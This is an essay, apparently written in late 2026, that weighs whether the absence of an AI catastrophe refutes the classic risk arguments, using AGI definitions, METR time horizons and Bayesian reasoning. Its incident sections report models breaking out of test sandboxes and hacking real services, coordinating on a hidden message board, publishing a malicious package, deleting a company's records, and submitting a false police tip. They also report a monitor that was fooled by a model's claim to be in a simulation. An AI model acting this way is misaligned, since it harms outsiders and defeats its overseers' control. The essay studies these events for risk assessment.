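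According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues think the growing autonomy of AI systems makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. David Danks, one of the four, warns of systems that can "dramatically impact the world without being mediated through a human". Chen and colleagues have argued most carefully for step 2, but they do not go on to step 4, and their definition leaves out the autonomy that worries them.

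Under an undemanding enough definition, AGI has existed for several years. In the 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the chatbots of the day had already achieved its most important parts. They conceded that those models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but what mattered to them was that the models could attempt almost any information task that someone could describe in words, including ones their designers had never thought of. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although any modern computer far exceeds it. They wrote that fixing every flaw would require superintelligence, which they called "a whole other project".

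Anyone making the argument must choose between a longer record and a more capable system. If AGI arrived in 2023, there have been three years without catastrophe, but for much of that time the system was a chatbot that struggled with arithmetic. The record shrinks to three months if AGI is dated to GPT-6 Astra, which is much more capable.

### Objections to the Nature comment

Several philosophers objected to the article in comments under the Daily Nous post. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence plausibly includes the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively, and complained that the comparison with the oracle barely addresses this. Conner has a point, since an analogy is a weak argument. But the argument about AGI and catastrophe fails either way. If Conner is right, current models may not be AGI, in which case step 2 is false. If Chen and colleagues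 are right, step 2 is true, but only in a sense of "AGI" that includes systems without goals, and the forecasts of catastrophe were not about those systems.

Daniel Story pointed out a tension in how the paper defines AGI. It uses the cognitive tasks humans can do as the standard, but dismisses the idea that AGI needs a body as human-centred bias, even though some of those tasks involve controlling one. A similar objection about autonomy seems stronger. Running a laboratory for a year and taking a lawsuit from the first complaint to the verdict are both cognitive tasks that humans do, and nobody can do either by answering one question at a time. If "almost all cognitive tasks" includes long projects, the definition requires a good deal of autonomy, and whether current systems meet it depends on how long they can work alone.

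Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being at all intelligent. This may be a good reason not to call language models intelligent, but it is no reason to fear them less, because a machine that planned very well would be equally dangerous whether or not philosophers called it intelligent.

According to the blog post *Turing cycles*, the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term people often use interchangeably with "superintelligence". The article distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, so the slip does little damage there. But it can mislead readers when someone quotes the article's conclusion in an argument about risk, because those who associate "AGI" with the machines of science fiction may think those machines have arrived.

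### How other definitions treat autonomy

OpenAI's charter is unusual in making autonomy part of its definition of AGI. Neither the oracle nor a model that needs a person to check each step would count as one of its "highly autonomous systems". This standard is much closer to what the classic risk arguments describe, but it is also much harder to show that a system meeting it exists.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system's performance separately from how autonomously people let it act. The performance levels run from "emerging", meaning about as good as an unskilled human or somewhat better, through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A competent system must match at least the median skilled adult, and an expert one must reach the 90th percentile. The paper puts the ChatGPT of 2023 at the emerging level of AGI. The autonomy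 levels run from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still decide whether to use them. The paper lists misalignment as an example of the risks at the fully autonomous level, so its scheme allows for AGI without that danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten equally weighted domains, which include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and speed, but not autonomy. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and the stronger models OpenAI has released since would probably score well above that. Even a system that scored 100% could in principle do nothing until someone asked it a question.

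One of the ten domains, storing new long-term memories, does matter for autonomy, though, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. An employee who forgot each day's work overnight would need a lot of supervision, however clever they were. Developers can partly make up for this by having an agent keep written notes, but a system could still do very well on short tests and be a poor choice to leave unsupervised for a month.

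### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, think it is a mistake to search for the right definition of AGI. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone* in 2025, after OpenAI released its o3 model and several commentators, including Tyler Cowen, declared it a kind of AGI. They ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when somebody has built it.

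They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone because nobody could doubt whether the bomb had exploded, and because its use had immediate effects on the world. They argue that AGI has neither feature. No level of capability would suddenly transform the economy, since companies still have to build products, train workers and reorganize themselves around the technology. They also object to the charter's definition, because whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends partly on what people allow it to do. For example, an AI system cannot replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run experiments on patients, and a laboratory test of the system could not show whether people will allow that.

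Narayanan and Kapoor's point about risk depends on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, while power is its ability to change its environment, which depends on the access people give it. They illustrate this with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Some of his criteria, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, are capabilities. Others, such as acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, are kinds of power that people can grant or refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep control of AI at any level of capability by limiting its access and overseeing its work.

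Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of the classic fears, but their essay does not support the argument. They write that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for safety. If so, people have no reason to be alarmed by AGI's arrival or reassured by having survived it. Their own case against the fears is that people can choose not to hand over control, which does not depend on whether anyone has declared AGI.

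The distinction is useful, but capability and power are not as independent as the essay suggests. A capable enough system may be able to get access nobody meant to give it, by finding a flaw in the software that confines it or by persuading someone to help. Yudkowsky defined his "dangerous" level partly by this ability. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment gained some power this way, though nowhere near enough to threaten humanity.

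Another reply is that people will choose to grant the access. Suppose one company's assistant asks for approval at every step, and a rival's assistant just does the job. Many customers will prefer the rival, so the cautious company has to loosen its limits or lose business. Price adds to this pressure. The newsletter Latent.Space estimates in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model does the work of an AI engineer for less than $6 an hour. An engineer who checked all that work would cost many times more than the model, so most of the saving comes from not checking.

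Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that governments can reinforce those reasons with regulation. This is convincing for mistakes that customers notice and are harmed by, such as an agent deleting their records, because the company would lose business. It is less convincing for risks that fall mostly on other people, or for a system that performs well until it has much more access. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a precedent, but the companies developing them kept human safety drivers for years and then removed them as the cars improved. Although that was probably the right decision for cars, a good record still led to less supervision, as happens in Bostrom's story before the treacherous turn.

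AI agents certainly have more access now, and fewer people use AI only as an oracle. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor observed that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, although people find that task trivial. OpenAI now advertises Astra for updating customer records, installing and testing software, and filling in a US tax return. These products don't prove that competition is the cause, because developers would also grant more access if the agents had become more reliable.

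### A chatbot, an agent and a team of agents

How much power a model has depends heavily on its setting. A chatbot without tools can only receive text from a user and send text back. It may know a great deal about hacking, but it can't connect to a computer. It can affect the outside world only through people who act on its answers, though their actions can have serious consequences. To escape human control, it would have to persuade many people to do things for it, across conversations it mostly could not remember. This system can be AGI in Chen and colleagues' sense, and it is hardly surprising that it has not taken over the world.

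The same model becomes an agent when it is connected to a program that carries out its instructions. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running code. The program performs the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the job is finished. With an email account, a payment card and internet access, the agent can hire people, rent computers and copy files. The Latent.Space testers, who ran Astra on more than 20 billion tokens (short fragments of text), report that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single run.

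An agent that works like this for days is much closer to what Carlsmith described. It makes plans and carries them out, and it can do a lot of damage before anyone checks its work. It meets all three of his conditions only if it is also good enough at the tasks that bring power and uses what it knows about its own situation when it plans. A clean record for agents of this kind would be better evidence than one for chatbots, though it would cover much less time.

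A large team of agents inside a company can do far more than one agent working alone, even if each agent in the team is no more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. The agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and their work includes developing later AI models. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

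It is less clear how closely people can watch the rest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At $6 an hour each, that would pay for about 160 agents working around the clock. Agents vary in cost, so the true number could be quite different, but nobody could read everything 160 agents write, so the researcher has to rely on summaries, automatic tests or other agents. Latent.Space found that Astra can direct and evaluate subordinate agents, including ones running on other models.

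Chen and colleagues' standard classifies all these systems the same way if they use the same model, even though their risks are very different. Someone who says "AGI" has been harmless may mostly be thinking of the chatbot, but the warnings apply much more to the team with access to a company's code and computers.

### How long a task agents can finish alone

Current agents' autonomy can be partly measured, and the best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers give agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long each would take a human expert (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

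METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. The calculation assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter. If b is 1, for example, an agent that succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks will succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks.

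METR warns that a time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can act on its own. Agents usually work several times faster than people. The measure is still relevant to autonomy because it indicates how big a job someone can give an agent and reasonably hope to get back finished.

The horizons have grown very quickly. In January 2026 the longest that METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that month that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March the next model, Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that those tests could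 not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On 20 November, METR published results from a new set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be close to the top of the range that Cotra thought likely.

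The trend is more certain than the exact figures. METR often has few or no human attempts at a task, so it has to estimate how long the task takes people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error would shift the date at which agents reach any given horizon by only about four months.

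Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take half an hour. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but the recent growth is in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI systems.

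A bigger problem is that METR's original tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can check, while ordinary work depends on knowing the project and the people, and often nobody can say exactly what a good result would be. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did show some progress at designing tests. Faisal notes that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below it.

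Results from inside companies suggest a similar gap. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI found its agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal, the estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

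Success rates of 46% on tasks that take a few hours and 80% on tasks that take 16 minutes can both be true. An agent may complete about half of the jobs that take an afternoon and still fail too often at shorter ones for anybody to stop checking its work. The 80% figure is probably more relevant to most employers, and even that success rate would be poor for a human employee.

By late 2026, agents can complete about a week of work on well-defined software tasks, but on real research tasks they are reliable only for minutes. If the METR trend continued, going from a working week to a working year of about 2,000 hours would take five to six doublings, or about 20 months, until mid-2028. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes, agents would need more than two years at the same pace just to reach a working week, and Naam argues that progress on real work has been much slower than that. METR has too few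 judgment tasks to settle this large disagreement yet.

These figures also measure only how much unsupervised work agents can do well, not how much people will let them do. People usually give agents more freedom as the agents become more competent, but a careless company could easily leave an unreliable one running for a month with access to everything. An agent that fails at half its tasks might still do considerable harm with the other half.

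Defenders of the classic fears can still reply that the warnings concerned systems with more autonomy than today's. This reply was strong when AGI meant a chatbot that could only answer questions. It is weaker now that agents work for days with internet access, and it will keep getting weaker if agents work for longer periods and companies keep widening their access. People who rely on it should say in advance how much autonomy would be enough to test the warnings. If agents had run year-long projects in most fields without supervision for several years, and no catastrophe had followed, it would be hard to maintain that the warnings were about even more independent systems.

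## Whether current systems have been harmless

Step 3, the claim that no catastrophe has followed, is true. But people who make the argument often also treat current systems as harmless, which is false. Families have blamed chatbots for deaths, criminals have used AI models to steal from companies, and in the summer of 2026 several models broke into computers that nobody had asked them to access.

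### What counts as a catastrophe

A bad event involving AI can fall into one of four classes:

- A catastrophe, as before, is human extinction, a permanent loss of control, or harm on a similar scale.
- A serious harm is a death, a grave injury or a large loss that falls well short of that.
- A minor incident is one in which a system does something it should not have done, at little cost to anyone.
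- A near miss does little damage, but could easily have done much more if one or two things had gone differently.

An event can be a near miss for serious harm and still be far from a catastrophe.

California law sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic." SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a leading AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

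OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under AI laws, says that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The older document covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Carlsmith's example of high-impact power-seeking was $1 trillion in damage, a thousand times California's figure, and he counted that as only a step on the way to catastrophe. An AI incident could therefore be "catastrophic" under California law without the classic fears having come true. None of the events below has been shown to reach even California's threshold.

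### Deaths, cyberattacks and influence campaigns

The most serious harms people have attributed to chatbots are deaths. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her.

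A settlement does not establish what caused a death, and the overall numbers don't help much either. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. The World Health Organization's figures imply about nine suicides a year per 100,000 people worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Chatbots could be causing or preventing hundreds of suicides a year without a noticeable change in the total.

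Even if every allegation is true, these deaths differ from what Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about. A chatbot that worsens a user's despair or delusions may well be misaligned, since its developers did not intend this, but it is not gathering resources or resisting correction. Under SB 53, such deaths would not count as a catastrophe, however many there were, because they do not come from a single incident.

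Criminals and spies have also used AI in cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Three months later it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions.

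Influence campaigns have achieved less, though they may be improving. OpenAI's first detailed report on them, in May 2024, described five covert operations that had used its models. None had gained a meaningful audience by doing so. In October 2026 The Record reported on a more successful Russian operation, which had used ChatGPT to forge documents that it passed off as leaks. Some of the operation's claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them.

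All these attacks and campaigns are cases of misuse, since people chose the targets. The classic risk arguments are mostly about other dangers, but these cases show that people can use current models to do real damage.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, found in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using AI in their operations. It also found documented cases of people using AI for manipulation, but described this as not yet widespread. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

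The conclusion about control weakens the argument, though it appears to support it. If the systems of early 2026 could not have escaped human control, the fact that they did not escape is no evidence about what more capable systems would do.

### Break-ins during tests

The experts' review came out five months before the most alarming incidents so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that OpenAI has not named (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Klein raised this episode with Huang. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees did not know about.

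On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

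In the incident that most worries Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public library that most Python programmers install their tools from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then accessed a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it identified the accounts as real. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in that incident, it usually continued the attack.

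Anthropic calls these incidents serious but narrow. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, and the company found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents, tried to evade oversight or pursued any further goal. This behavior is very different from an attempt to take over the world, but Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a machine could cause trouble without an ambitious or hostile goal. A model that attacks strangers to finish an exercise is a fair small-scale example of their point.

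The Python package was also a near miss. Fifteen installations is a small number for a library that programmers worldwide rely on, and a package installed more often could have caused serious harm. But nobody has described a plausible way for the incident to end in anything close to a catastrophe, so it was not a near miss for one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

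AISI's figure of nine in 43 is a high rate, 21%. But when Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, it found no incidents of comparable severity beyond the three it had already disclosed and a fourth, from January 2026. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehavior, because a model's record depends heavily on what people ask it to do and what they connect it to. AISI had asked a very capable model to hack something and had given it access to the internet, while most of the 481 million records came from settings with much less scope for harm.

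### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The cases fall into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data without the required token or payment, and got round the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins.

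In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model used the page's form to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields blank.

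This was a minor incident, although a false lead in a murder case could have been serious if a detective had believed it. Anthropic did not tell the police until 7 October, more than 11 weeks after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

Other incidents took even longer to discover. Anthropic did not find the January 2026 break-in until August, because its first search had missed the relevant records. It also changed its explanation of the break-ins. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real.

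These delays are a reason to doubt any claim that smaller incidents are rare, but not to doubt step 3, because a catastrophe could not go unnoticed for seven months. Most of what the public knows about smaller incidents comes from the companies involved, which have had to search their own records for incidents they had missed.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI has twice paused training because of safety concerns. The first pause, in the summer, lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. The second began in late September 2026, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. That November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now contains and monitors such models.

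OpenAI paused frontier training because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that, at about the same time, OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

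OpenAI announced in late October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access during their training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

The model's internet access was limited, and nobody has reported that it harmed anyone, so the event behind the pause was at most a near miss. The incidents of 2026 fit Carlsmith's forecast of warning shots well. They also fit Huang's view that containment is an engineering problem, because in each case engineers found the fault and tightened the controls. The record so far cannot show whether this approach will keep working as the systems become more capable.

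### Evidence that precautions kept things quiet

The lack of a catastrophe might be due to the systems being well behaved or too weak to cause one, or to people restricting and monitoring them. If precautions are the explanation, the argument could do real damage, because someone who concluded that the fears were overstated might remove those precautions.

Anthropic's study of its own incidents provides some of the most direct evidence for precautions. The incidents occurred in tests where the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that the company puts on its released models, as is standard for such tests. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three main incidents. A separate filter that stops dangerous actions by its coding tool would have blocked two. A third type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning,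 would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept stating that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

Some of the good behavior that customers see comes from software that would stop a model from behaving badly, but that can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic thinks bad behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. And when some of the most capable models had internet access and no safeguards, they broke into a few organizations and then either finished their tasks or stopped. That is bad, but it suggests that the safeguards have been preventing break-ins rather than catastrophes.

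Companies have also held models back. On 7 August OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It slowed the model's development and suspended internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. (Forlini reports that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a critical risk, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says only that it "may".) OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month later. At the end of September it delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

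OpenAI's precautions were expensive enough to be good evidence that it took the danger seriously. It estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold even after the first pause. A cynic might say that calling a model too dangerous to release is excellent advertising, but a company that only wanted to advertise could have found a less expensive way. OpenAI could still have been mistaken about how great the danger was.

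The most forceful precaution came from the US government. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted that October, and they did not return until 1 July. This showed that the government can take a model off the market. But customers used the models both before and after those 19 days, so the withdrawal explains very little of the safety record of current systems.

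Timing is a more general problem for the claim that precautions have prevented a catastrophe. OpenAI's two pauses and its strictest monitoring date from the second half of 2026. Anthropic first applied its stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, before establishing whether that model needed them. None of these measures can explain why nothing terrible happened in 2023 or 2024. The most likely explanation for those years is that the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

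### Evidence from models with few safeguards

The best evidence against the explanation that precautions have prevented disaster comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model cannot monitor its users or withdraw it, and users can train away much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If safeguards were the only thing preventing a disaster with current AI, somebody should have caused one with an open-weight model by now.

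Rohit Krishnan makes this point in *The AI vibe shift*, a Freethink essay published after the release of GPT-5. He notes that ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had released models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Many of these models had "very limited safety training" by the American standards of 2023, but he writes that "no worldwide Pentagon hacks" followed.

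This is a strong reply to anyone who predicted that models of that size would be disastrous without strict controls. It is weaker as a general case against precautions, partly for a reason found in Krishnan's own essay. He argues that people make technology safe as they build it, because nobody would drive a car that blew up every so often. If so, precautions explain much of the safety record so far. Krishnan could fairly answer that he means the ordinary engineering companies would do anyway, not the special rules inspired by fears about AI. But those fears are part of the reason companies built filters to block requests for help with hacking or biological weapons, and it is hard to say whether ordinary engineering or the fears deserve the credit for them.

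A gap in Anthropic's safeguards provided another, unplanned test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure on platforms used by the company's outside contractors, a few of whom exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody reached customer data or took the models themselves, and no biological attack followed.

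But 133 million conversations are less reassuring than they sound. Filters against biological weapons exist to stop the very rare person who wants to kill many people but lacks the expertise. Contractors paid to chat with a model are unlikely to include such a person, so there was probably nobody for the missing filters to stop. Open-weight models are a better test in this respect because anyone can use them, including people with terrible intentions.

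Defenders of the precautions explanation reply that open-weight models lag behind the most capable models, now by some months. The open models in Krishnan's essay date from 2025 or earlier, while the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere involved some of the best closed models of 2026. Companies released somewhat older capabilities with few safeguards and no disaster followed, but this does not show what would happen if anyone could download Mythos 5 or Astra and run it without filters.

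The lag also gives other people time to prepare. If a closed model can find a dangerous flaw in widely used software, the model's developer can report it, and engineers can fix it before an open model with the same skill becomes available. In that case, the controls on closed models help make open ones less dangerous, so the record of open-weight models is imperfect evidence of what would happen without precautions.

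The reply is sound, but each time an open model catches up with an older closed one and nothing terrible happens, the precautions on the older model look less necessary, at least in retrospect. By that standard, the safeguards on the models of 2024 probably did not prevent a catastrophe. Nobody can yet separate the effect of the precautions on the closed models of late 2026 from the effect of those models' own limits. If open models keep trailing closed ones by some months, open-weight models as good at hacking as the Astra of August 2026 will probably be available during 2027. OpenAI could slow Astra down while it worked on safeguards, but no company or government can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

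## What years without a catastrophe can show

Precautions probably explain only part of why there has been no catastrophe. How much the lack of one should reassure someone depends on what that person feared. The earlier example of a person at even odds treated "the fears are right" as a single possibility, but most of the classic risk arguments concern systems more capable than today's. Representing those arguments requires at least three possibilities: AI is safe at every level of capability, it is dangerous at the present level, or it is dangerous only at higher levels.

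### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In its odds form it compares two hypotheses, A and B, after some evidence E has come in:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E given A) / P(E given B))

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which is how much more probable A seemed than B before the evidence came in. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is true. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the evidence seems.

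The numbers below are illustrative and don't estimate the real risk. In this example, the probability of getting this far without a catastrophe is 0.3 if AI is dangerous at the present level, and 1 if either of the other hypotheses is true.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a quiet record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe at every level | 0.40 | 1 | 0.465 |
| AI is dangerous at the present level | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.070 |
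| AI is dangerous only at higher levels | 0.40 | 1 | 0.465 |

The last column comes from multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a quiet record, which gives 0.40, 0.06 and 0.40, and dividing each result by their sum, 0.86. The quiet record raises the odds that AI is safe at every level, rather than dangerous now, from 2:1 to about 6.7:1, but leaves the odds that it is safe at every level, rather than dangerous later, at 1:1.

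The total probability of danger falls from 0.60 to about 0.535. This is the weak conclusion, and anyone who started with these numbers would be wrong not to lower their estimate. But the strong conclusion doesn't follow, because danger is still more likely than not. Even a record that ruled out danger at the present level would reduce the total only to 0.50. Higher levels, which are still in the future, now account for 87% of the remaining danger, up from two-thirds.

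Different starting probabilities can give very different results. Someone who put 0.55 on danger at the present level and only 0.05 on danger at higher levels would also start at a total of 0.60 but end at 0.35. The quiet record is therefore a good reply to people who expected today's systems to be disastrous, but a poor one to Bostrom, who expected the trouble later. The figure of 0.3 should also be closer to 1 if precautions would probably have prevented a catastrophe even with dangerous systems, and the quiet record is then weaker evidence.

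### Years, models and conversations

One objection is that four years sounds like little evidence only if we count years instead of conversations. People have had billions of conversations with AI systems, and none ended in catastrophe.

Statisticians have a simple way to handle events that have never happened. Suppose that each of n trials has the same chance p of disaster, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all n pass quietly is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the risk per trial:

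p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

ChatGPT came out four years ago. If each year since then is one trial, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk of catastrophe is about 53%. Even at that level of risk, there would have been a one-in-twenty chance of four years without a catastrophe.

When n is above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with some procedure. For 100 billion conversations, the bound is 3 in 100 billion per conversation. This is far smaller than 53%, but it allows the same yearly risk, because 100 billion conversations over four years is 25 billion a year, and at that volume the tiny risks add up to 53% a year.

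The rate per conversation is also meaningful only if each conversation is an independent chance of disaster, which is doubtful because millions of people talk to copies of the same model. If that model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or would cause one only with access that nobody has given it, the billionth conversation adds almost nothing to what the first million showed. If the danger comes from new models, it makes more sense to count generations of models. Ten generations without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of 26% on the risk per generation, but only if later generations are no more dangerous than earlier ones, which the two sides dispute.

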